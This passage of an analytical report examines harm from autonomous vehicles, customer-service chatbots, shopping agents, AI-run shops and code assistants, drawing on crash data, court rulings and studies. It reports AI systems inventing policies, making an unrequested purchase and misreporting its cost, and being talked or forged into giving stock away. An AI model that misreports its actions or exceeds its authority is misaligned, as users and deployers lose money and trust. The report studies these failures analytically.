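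These figures are evidence that autonomy can reduce harm even when nobody is there to catch its errors. But they measure the combined effect of all the factors per mile, including other drivers' mistakes, so they can't show how much of the reduction came from fewer errors and how much from less severe collisions.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of total mileage in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of roads its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It then weights the crash rates by where in each city its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison for either.

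Waymo also counts its crashes per vehicle, so it counts human drivers' crashes the same way. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's per-vehicle rate with ordinary crash totals would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

Waymo raises the human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury because US estimates suggest that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. If the correction multiplies the police figure by 1/0.68, removing it lowers the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

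Kusano and colleagues used the method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that compared Waymo's crashes with human benchmarks by crash type over 56.7 million miles. The newer figures apply the same method to almost five times the distance, but Waymo updates them itself, without a new peer review each time.

### Objections to the comparison

Quartz, relaying a *Los Angeles Times* report, notes that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or studies with its partners, and that critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report its crashes to NHTSA, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. This makes it hard to hide a crash with injuries, though Cruise's omission shows that a company's account can be incomplete. Waymo's reply is less convincing on the benchmark, because Waymo's researchers chose the adjustments.

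Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes belong in the serious-injury count, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. The count is only three, so if three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be about 90% instead of 95%. Chance alone creates similar uncertainty, since three observed crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%, assuming the benchmark is exact.

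The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways so far, and only areas the company has mapped in advance. The location weighting partly addresses this by comparing the cars with people driving in the same parts of the same cities, but it cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The cities in the comparison also get little snow. The results therefore don't show how safe the cars are on freeways, on icy roads, or in places Waymo has not chosen to serve.

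The average human driver may be too easy a standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it is measuring the change from current conditions and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer safety equipment does not explain much of the gap. The study is only a partial check on the benchmark, because drivers of newer cars can still be drunk or distracted.

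The fatality rate of driverless cars is still uncertain. A fleet with no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles could still have a true rate as high as about 1.1 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison and instead includes deaths in its serious-injury category. In simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish the fatality rate on real roads.

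Waymo's cars can still ask remote staff for information in unusual situations, so the results reflect both the cars and that support.

Cheap robotaxis could also increase total driving. Waymo argues that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that threshold depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. If each robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one, injury crashes fall by 82%, and robotaxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. If people take robotaxis instead of walking or staying at home, every new mile adds some risk.

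### One fault in every car

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same moment, which human drivers usually don't. All of Uber's Volvo XC90 test cars had the same system as the one that crashed in Tempe, and the test fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. Those trips had not ruled out a fault that would appear when someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

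Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis has a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of stopping dead in traffic. If the stoppages are independent, the fleet averages one a day and will almost never have ten. If they all come from a shared fault, all 1,000 cars stop at once on one day in 1,000, and none stop on the other days. The average is still one a day, but a city could handle single stoppages with a tow truck, while 1,000 at once could block ambulances across whole districts.

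An unusual event, such as the failure of a city's traffic lights, could have this effect by putting every car into the same unfamiliar situation. Waymo's record does not rule this out, because its figures combine many software versions, and a new release could introduce a fault that would not appear in data from earlier ones. Waymo relies on pre-release tests to catch such faults.

Shared software also lets a company correct every car, although not always quickly. A month after the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024). In September 2016, more than four months after the Williston crash, Tesla sent its whole fleet an update that shortened how long drivers could go without touching the wheel. After three warnings, automatic steering would switch off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. These updates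 could reduce risk across a whole fleet, which no driver can do by learning from a crash, but they came only after someone had been hurt.

### What US crash reports can compare

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without that window, the Tempe crash could count as manual driving, because the operator's steering disengaged the system 0.02 seconds before impact.

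NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current thresholds, which require more reports for automated driving systems than for Level 2 systems.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
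| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something |

NHTSA expects about 3,704 new crash reports a year for Level 2 and 5,425 for Levels 3 to 5. The higher total doesn't show that driverless cars are more dangerous, because the reporting rules differ. It includes 2,615 monthly reports of minor crashes, which Level 2 manufacturers don't have to submit. Without them, 2,810 remain, fewer than for Level 2, and some of these are towing cases that would not have to be reported at Level 2 either.

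Even with identical thresholds, the totals would not give a crash rate, because the order does not collect mileage. Level 2 cars' 3,704 reports, against 2,810 for the other group, would mean a rate about a third higher if both groups had driven the same distance, but less than a seventh of the other group's rate if Level 2 cars had driven ten times as far. Level 2 systems in private cars probably cover far more miles than robotaxis, but many of those miles may be on highways, where conditions differ from city centres. A fair ranking would need the mileage driven with each system switched on, broken down by type of road.

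Manufacturers also differ in what share of their crashes they learn about. A robotaxi operator monitors its own fleet, but most Level 2 cars belong to private owners. NHTSA warned in 2022 that a manufacturer without a data connection to its cars may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer with better data may therefore report more crashes because it detects more. Of the first 392 Level 2 crashes in the database, only 98 had a known injury severity.

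The reports don't establish who caused a crash either. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes in which a Level 4 or 5 system had been on during the 30 seconds before the crash. Among light vehicles, another vehicle struck the automated one in 94% of same-direction sideswipes and 95% of crashes that involved reversing. Some of those crashes happened when a passenger opened a door into traffic. Crashes without a safety driver increased as driverless mileage grew, so the rise alone doesn't show that the software got worse.

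NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It has declined to collect mileage routinely. It has also declined to require reports of near misses or of automated interventions that prevented a collision, because of the extra work for companies. The database therefore has no count of the times a Level 2 driver corrected the car in time, so nobody can use it to estimate how often human supervision works.

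## Customer service and shopping from wrong answers to unwanted transactions

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about the airline's rules usually has little to compare the answer with, unlike a driver, who can look at the road and see that the car has made a mistake. The customer is likely to act on the answer even if it is wrong. Service chatbots that only answer questions are in advisory mode, but the person who decides what to do with the answer is a member of the public who can't see how the system works. Shopping agents go further and complete the purchase themselves.

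### A refund rule that Air Canada did not have

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not grant the reduction after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a web page with the correct policy.

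According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and a return ticket for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt did not accept the airline's offer of a C$200 coupon.

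The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. That finding requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on the statement. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

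Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, or C$812.02 in all. (The fares and taxes itemised in the decision imply damages of C$670.88, and two slips in addition explain the difference.)

Sookman (2024) calls the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, so it is better evidence of how liability can arise than of a settled rule.

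The chatbot made no bookings or payments. Its error took effect because a customer believed it, which the tribunal considered reasonable. Giving advice instead of acting reduces the probability that an error is carried out only when the person receiving the advice has some reason to doubt it and some way to check it. A refund could have reversed the loss at any time, but only Air Canada could pay one, and getting it took 15 months and a legal order.

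### An invented login policy at Cursor

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Some asked customer support why and received an e-mail from "Sam". According to eWeek, "Sam" told one user that Cursor was designed to work with one device per subscription as a security feature.

No such policy existed, and Sam was an AI system. The story spread among software developers, some of whom reportedly cancelled their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

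Sam only advised customers about their logins and changed nothing in their accounts, but it sent its e-mails autonomously, without a person approving them. Wang and colleagues point out that the reply came through the company's own support channel, so customers took it as an official statement. The logouts were a fault, but Sam invented an explanation that presented the inconvenience as deliberate and permanent, which gave customers a reason to leave.

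How much Cursor lost is unclear because Goldman reports cancellations but not how many. Truell could withdraw the false policy with a single post, but that does not bring back customers who have already switched to another product. Air Canada's loss from one wrong answer was the price of a refund, while Cursor's depended on how many people read about the answer, most of whom had probably never written to Sam.

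### Operator's unrequested purchase

OpenAI's Operator, released as a preview in early 2025, was an agent that carried out tasks in its own web browser. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, but it bought some instead, as he recounts in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025).

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase of $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest was delivery, service, bag and priority fees and a tip. Operator had not asked for permission, and it reported the total as $19.68.

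Fowler bore the cost, and his account mentions no refund. The eggs arrived at his door, so cancelling the order was no longer possible.

The same week, he had asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan. It reported one at $13 a month, which seemed implausibly low because he was paying $68. He checked the browser and saw that Operator had missed a minus sign and the plan would reduce his bill by $13. This mistake was arguably larger than the egg purchase, since it understated a monthly bill by more than $40. But he lost only the time he spent checking, because Operator had reported a price without acting on it, whereas it had already bought the eggs.

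OpenAI had intended Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to send confirmations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the company had also trained the agent to hand control to the user when a task required payment details. This safeguard did not help because Fowler's card was already saved in his Instacart account, so once he had logged in, the purchase required no payment details.

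OpenAI's later agent mode in ChatGPT also asks before making purchases, and AARP reports that the company trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. This training makes an unwanted payment less likely but still possible, whereas an agent with no access to a saved card cannot charge it.

### Shops run by Claude

Operator made one purchase, whereas Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety company, gave an agent a shop to run, which required repeated decisions about stock and prices. The first version, nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products.

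Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists the errors Claudius made. It set prices for metal cubes without researching their cost and sold them at a loss. Staff talked it into discounts, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Conventional accounts of harm can leave out a missed sale like this, because no payment goes wrong and nobody complains.

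Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* reports that the shop started with $1,000 and ended worth less than $800. Futurism, citing Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker*, reports that a sale of tungsten cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day. The experiment bore the loss, while customers got bargains. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, could raise its prices at any time, but that would not recover stock already sold too cheaply.

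The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and made many other changes. According to Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It could create payment links to collect a customer's money before placing an order. It still had no access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase. Purchasing was therefore in advisory mode, even though Claudius negotiated with customers on its own.

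Anthropic also added a second agent as a chief executive to supervise the first. After that, discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared over the course of the phase. The supervisor deserves limited credit. It approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, rejecting just over a hundred. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave away revenue too. Anthropic notes that the two agents used the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. The better results could have come from the newer models, the tools, the stricter procedures or customers who had grown tired of haggling. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate these explanations.

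People still caught errors that both agents had missed. The agents were ready to agree to a contract for 400 pounds of onions, for delivery in January at a price fixed in advance, until a staff member told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. The supervisor cancelled the plan before it took effect. Without the warning, a $260 deal could have led to legal trouble out of proportion to its price.

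### The newsroom vending machine

In November 2025 Anthropic lent a version of the shop to The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters set out to manipulate it. Its instruction was again to make a profit. The first version, on the older model, resisted while only a few people had access, but nearly 70 journalists then joined the chat and persuaded it to set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By that point the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

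Anthropic then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added the supervising agent. The two agents enforced prices for a while, until a reporter presented forged company documents. Both agents accepted them and made everything free again.

The experiment is poor evidence of how an ordinary shop would fare, since the customers were trying to break it and Anthropic wanted them to. Anthropic also said the model had fewer guardrails than the ones it offers to the public. But the experiment does show that a better model and an AI supervisor were not enough to withstand determined customers.

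The losses were mostly permanent. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which a shop would take back, but the fish stayed as a pet.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025), which summarises the newspaper's story, gives a starting balance of $1,000 and a limit of $80 per purchase. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so somebody or something must have allowed an exception. More importantly, a purchase limit does not restrict prices, so it could not have stopped Claudius from giving away an entire fridge of stock.

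### The same error with a card and with cryptocurrency

On 18 March 2025, about 55.5 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network, left a wallet connected to AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. Wang and colleagues value the ETH at about $106,200. Someone had gained access to the agent's dashboard and used it to have the funds sent.

The project's maintainer and the agent explained the loss differently. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes the maintainer as denying that anyone had manipulated the AI and blaming unauthorised access to the dashboard. Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the agent's own posts described being "baited" into the transfer and at one point put the loss at only 30 ETH. Those posts are weak evidence, as was Operator's report that the eggs cost $19.68. If the maintainer is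 right, the model may have made no error, and the failure was in controlling who could give it orders. Even so, the intrusion led to a six-figure loss because the agent could send money without further approval.

The agent used the wallet to build model portfolios, and the project bore the direct loss. AIXBT's token was also down more than 21% that day, so its holders may have lost money too, although the project's loss may not have caused the drop. The maintainer's team paused the dashboard and moved its keys to prevent further losses. Neither outlet reports that the team recovered the funds.

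The payment system made recovery difficult. When someone disputes a credit card payment, their bank can reverse the charge and recover the money from the merchant, though the merchant can contest this. Once a cryptocurrency network has confirmed a transfer, no bank can reverse it, and the sender usually depends on the recipient to return the money. An exchange may freeze an account, and the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze their coins, but someone has to act before the money moves on.

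Suppose an agent pays $100 to the wrong seller, and each successful recovery takes $10 worth of effort. If card users recover such payments 80% of the time, their average loss is 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $10 = $28. If cryptocurrency users recover them only 5% of the time, their average loss is $95.50. With these invented recovery rates, the same mistake costs more than three times as much when the payment is made in cryptocurrency.

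The outcome of a card payment dispute is also less certain when an agent made the payment. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a purchase is not unauthorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. Fowler had logged Operator in to an account with a saved card, and he received the eggs, so a bank might reasonably treat this as a dispute between him and OpenAI.

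Even a successful dispute may only move the loss from the buyer to the seller. If a bank had refunded Fowler at the shop's expense, the shop would have lost both the eggs and the money, although it had filled the order correctly.

### Spending limits and payment mandates

Companies that build payment systems for agents have tried to limit losses in advance. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in September 2025, gives the agent a payment token instead of the card itself. The token works only with a particular merchant, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that ChatGPT users could fill an Instacart basket and pay for it within the chat, using its Instant Checkout system.

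Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A user who is present signs a mandate for a specific basket at a specific price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, signs a mandate in advance with conditions that can include a price limit. Google designed its broader Universal Commerce Protocol, launched in January 2026, to work with these mandates.

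Both approaches would have helped with Fowler's egg order. If the shop had required a signed basket, Operator could not have completed the order without Fowler's signature, and the basket would have shown him the real total instead of the agent's $19.68. With a token limited to $20, the $31.43 charge would have failed even if he had approved it by mistake.

The size of the limit matters less if an agent can pay repeatedly. The most it can lose is:

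**maximum loss = the smaller of (number of payments × limit per payment) and the total budget**

If an agent has a limit of $50 per purchase and places the same mistaken $50 order 40 times, it spends $2,000. A total budget of $100 would stop it after two orders. At Knight Capital, a faulty trading program placed millions of small orders. A limit on each order would have done little there without a working limit on the total position.

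These controls do not cover several kinds of error. An agent can buy the wrong product within its budget, and the purchase may then be harder to dispute because the signed mandate makes it look authorised. Users can also sign baskets without checking them. The controls apply only to payments that pass through them, so an agent may be able to avoid them by logging in to a shop where the user has saved a card.

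A payment limit would not have stopped errors that did not involve paying, such as Sam inventing a policy, Air Canada's chatbot promising a refund or Claudius setting its prices to zero. Companies can handle some of these separately, for instance by preventing an agent from selling below cost, but they first have to recognise that a promise or a discount can cost as much as a purchase.

### How often agents get transactions wrong

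None of these cases provides an error rate, and neither do the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. In 261 of them, an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and the researchers rated 91 of those 261 as high autonomy.

Benchmarks do provide rates, though for simulated customers. One of the best known for customer service is *τ-bench*, which the AI company Sierra published in 2024. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. The agent under test can look up and change orders or bookings, but must follow a written company policy. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In the original results, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a retail task was below 25%. Newer models do much better.

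An agent can also fail a task without making a wrong transaction. Refusing a refund the customer is owed counts as a failure, just as refunding the wrong order does, but no money moves. To estimate harm, a deployer would need to separate actions wrongly taken from actions wrongly withheld and know the amount involved in each.

The harm also depends on how many mistakes customers catch before paying. Wang and colleagues observe that safety benchmarks hold the user's role fixed, so they do not measure how often a person could have stopped or undone an action. OpenAI's statement to Fowler gave no figure for how often Operator skipped the confirmation step, saying only "occasionally".

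## Code assistants and insecure suggestions

A flaw in suggested code can go unnoticed for years, because the program may do everything its owner asked while also letting strangers read its data. By contrast, when a shopping agent buys the wrong thing, the charge usually appears on the customer's card within minutes.

In advisory mode, a code assistant proposes code and a programmer accepts, edits or rejects it. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in June 2021, suggests the next lines while the programmer types. The code it suggests may be vulnerable to SQL injection. Suppose a web page asks for a visitor's name and pastes whatever they type into a command for the site's database. The page works for anyone who types a real name, but a visitor who types part of a command instead may be able to read or delete other people's records.

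### From a suggestion to a break-in

A flawed suggestion does harm only if a programmer accepts it, reviewers and tests miss it, the company releases the program, and an attacker uses the flaw before anyone fixes it. The invented numbers below compare a programmer whose colleague reviews the code with a user who can't read code and publishes whatever the assistant writes.

| | Programmer and reviewer | User who can't read code |
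|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flawed suggestions | 50 | 50 |
| Flaws accepted | 20 | 50 |
| Flaws in the released program | 5 | 50 |
| Flaws exploited before a fix | 1 | 25 |

The error rate is 5% in both columns. The execution probability, here the chance that a flaw reaches a live product, is 0.1 with review and 1 without it. This difference accounts for a factor of ten in the last row, and slower repair accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

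Undoing a security flaw in time means fixing it before an attacker uses it. If owners fix a small share *f* of the remaining flaws each month, attackers exploit a small share *a*, and neither share changes, the chance of a timely fix is roughly:

***u* = *f* / (*f* + *a*)**

In the first column, owners fix 8% a month and attackers exploit 2%, so *u* is 0.8. In the second, owners fix only 2% because few of them know what to look for, and *u* falls to 0.5.

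A security flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, but the potential harm can grow without any further mistake. A flaw that exposes ten test users in January may expose ten thousand customers by December. Some bad suggestions are harmless at first and become dangerous later. For example, assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, as *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) notes. An attacker can then register a package under the invented name, add malicious code and wait for programmers to install it.

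Code review is also less effective than its average record suggests, because reviewers see only the flaws that the programmer missed, and these tend to be subtle.

### What the first experiments found

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues measured how often Copilot suggested vulnerable code. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that an obvious completion could introduce a particular weakness. Copilot's suggestions produced 1,689 valid programs, about 40% of which contained the weakness being tested. For 24 of the 54 unfinished programs in the main set, Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable.

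The security of the suggestions depended heavily on the surrounding code. For one database task, 6 of 25 suggestions were open to SQL injection. When the researchers added a secure database function to the same file, none of the 18 valid suggestions was vulnerable. When they added an insecure one instead, 17 of 18 were. A programmer who accepts one insecure suggestion may therefore receive more like it.

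Nobody in this experiment could reject a suggestion, so it measured an error rate, not what ends up in finished programs. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied programmers working with an assistant in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related tasks. Everyone could search the web, but only 33 could also consult an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. On four of the tasks, those with the assistant wrote secure answers less often.

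| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in C, showed no clear difference. These percentages come from very few people. For example, the 21% who signed a message securely without the assistant were three participants. When Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

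The participants' confidence did not match their results. On every task, those with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it rated theirs. On the folder task, participants with insecure answers trusted the assistant much more than participants with secure answers did. The assistant gave one participant signing code that wouldn't run because a line was missing. The participant added the line, wrote tests that checked only whether the code worked, and submitted the code after it passed, although it was insecure.

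*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. In this experiment, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, some with suggestions from a Codex model and some without. Those with suggestions produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. Students in the assisted group wrote 63% of their bugs themselves, and 36% came from suggestions they accepted. The paper concludes that the assistant introduced no new security risk, which is a little stronger than its figure supports. Another 47 students signed up but did not complete code for analysis, and the comparison could be biased if the assistant affected who dropped out.

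### Why the results differ

The 40% figure in the Pearce experiment comes from tasks the researchers chose because they were risky. Sandoval and colleagues cite another study that checked Copilot's answers to general programming problems and found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of cases. The two studies used different detection tools, but the choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap. Applying the 40% rate to all the code an assistant writes would greatly overstate the number of flaws.

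The two experiments with programmers also used different kinds of tasks. Most tasks in the Perry experiment required knowledge that running the program doesn't reveal, such as which encryption library is safe. Memory mistakes, the main danger in C, often crash the program, so a student is more likely to notice them. The two experiments had consistent results for C. No participant in the Perry experiment copied the assistant's C code directly, partly because the assistant often answered in another language.

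Time may also have mattered. Participants in the Perry experiment had up to two hours in total, while those in the Sandoval experiment had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests. The Sandoval experiment also used a weaker model. The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell which factor mattered most.

Programmers without an assistant also did badly. On each of the four tasks in the table, at most half of them wrote a secure answer. Programmers were also copying insecure code long before AI could write it. Perry and colleagues cite a study that found that 15.4% of Android apps contained snippets copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and that 97.9% of those apps had vulnerabilities. The harm an assistant adds is the difference between the results with it and what people would otherwise have written or copied, so it can't be measured from the assistant's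 error rate alone.

### Newer benchmarks and real projects

Developers have long since replaced the models in these experiments. In a 2023 replication of the Pearce experiment, the share of insecure suggestions had already fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*.

More recent benchmarks test whether a program works and then whether an attacker could break into it. Both tests are needed because a program that does nothing can easily pass a security test. *BaxBench*, which Vero and colleagues published in 2025, tests models on writing 392 back ends, the part of a web application that handles its data. The best model in the original results, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could exploit about half of each model's working programs.

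*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 61% of the requests, but the code was both working and secure for only 10.5%. The researchers selected requests that human programmers had originally implemented insecurely, so these figures don't show that the agent was worse than people.

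Both sets of scores come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about the error rates of assistants in late 2026. The gap between working code and secure code may persist even as the scores change, because users complain when a feature doesn't work but rarely notice when it is insecure.

Evidence from real projects can also show whether programmers keep insecure suggestions. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined Copilot snippets that programmers had kept in projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. About a quarter of the JavaScript snippets had security issues, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). These flaws may not have caused harm, because a project on GitHub may have no users and nothing worth stealing.

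CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, are closer to real danger. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports 35 new CVEs from AI-generated code in March 2026, up from six in January. It says Georgia Tech puts the true number at five to ten times the number detected, which would mean roughly 175 to 350 for March. Any such estimate is uncertain because accepted suggestions often leave no trace of their origin. The counts also don't account for how much AI-written code was released. If programmers released six times as much in March as in January, flaws would rise about sixfold at the same error rate.

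### Missing access rules in 170 Lovable apps

Lovable, a Swedish company, sells a tool that builds whole websites and apps from descriptions in plain language, a practice called vibe coding. The customer decides whether to publish the result, but many customers can't read the code, so their approval provides little check on it.

Lovable connected its customers' apps to outside databases, often run by the company Supabase. Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) explains that the app in a visitor's browser sent requests straight to the database, using a key that anyone could see. This was safe only if the database had correct rules about which rows each visitor could read or change. Without such rules, a visitor could edit a request to retrieve every row in a table.

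Matt Palmer worked for Replit, one of Lovable's competitors. In March 2025 he found that he could read the e-mail addresses of about 500 people on Linkable, a site built with Lovable. He and a colleague then scanned the homepages of 1,645 apps from Lovable's own showcase. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that 170 of them (10.3%) had inadequate access rules. The scan did not look behind login pages, so it may have missed others. The showcased apps were not a random sample, and Palmer had a commercial interest in the result, although he published his method.

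Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that the exposed data included names, financial information and secret keys for AI services. A thief could use the keys to run up charges for Lovable's customers. Another engineer said in April that he had got into several of the showcased sites within 47 minutes and found home addresses and personal debts.

Lovable had told users that their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but it also suggested a human security review for sensitive data. That left the review to customers who had often chosen the tool because they couldn't program. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and records Lovable's objection that customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data.

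In late April, Lovable added an automatic security scan. According to Palmer, the scan checked whether access rules existed, but not whether they were correct. A customer with a useless rule could therefore pass the scan and feel safer than before.

A partial repair left Linkable insecure. When Palmer tested the site again in May, the database appeared to apply its rules to logged-in users, but he got in by removing the login details from his request. He could also add a record marked "paid" without paying. Palmer said a Lovable employee actively maintained the site, so inexperienced customers were not the only ones who missed the problem.

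### An access check the wrong way round

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan described a different flaw in one Lovable app for education. The AI had written a check meant to restrict certain functions to administrators. The check instead blocked all logged-in users and admitted anyone who wasn't logged in. *The app that looked fine and wasn't* (2026) reports that the same mistake appeared in several important functions.

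Strangers could read users' data, delete accounts and see students' submitted work in an app hosted by Lovable, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*. The Next Web reports 18,697 exposed records, including 4,538 student accounts. Lovable had featured the app on a page where it drew more than 100,000 views. Anyone who tried the restricted functions while logged out could have discovered the flaw, but a customer who checks only that an app does what they asked has little reason to try this.

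Khan found this reversed check in one app. Almost a year earlier, Palmer's scan had found 170 apps with missing or inadequate database rules. Wang and colleagues merge these findings when they state that the reversed check shipped in more than 170 applications. The 170 apps shared a type of error that Lovable's design made easy, but the individual mistakes may have differed.

### Repeated flaws at an unchanged error rate

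At the 10.3% rate in Palmer's scan, about 170 of 1,645 apps have inadequate access rules, and about 10,300 of 100,000 apps would. The number rises as people use the tool more, even if the tool gets no worse. The Next Web reports that Lovable had eight million users by April 2026.

Repetition also makes each flaw easier to exploit. Attackers who must study every website separately will ignore most small ones. When thousands of apps share a design, an attacker can write one script and run it against them all, much as Palmer did for his scan. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists the Lovable attack as automatable. Automation raises *a*, the share of flaws that attackers exploit each month, in the formula for *u*. The entry records only proof-of-concept exploitation, so the 170 apps are firm evidence of latent harm but much weaker evidence of actual losses.

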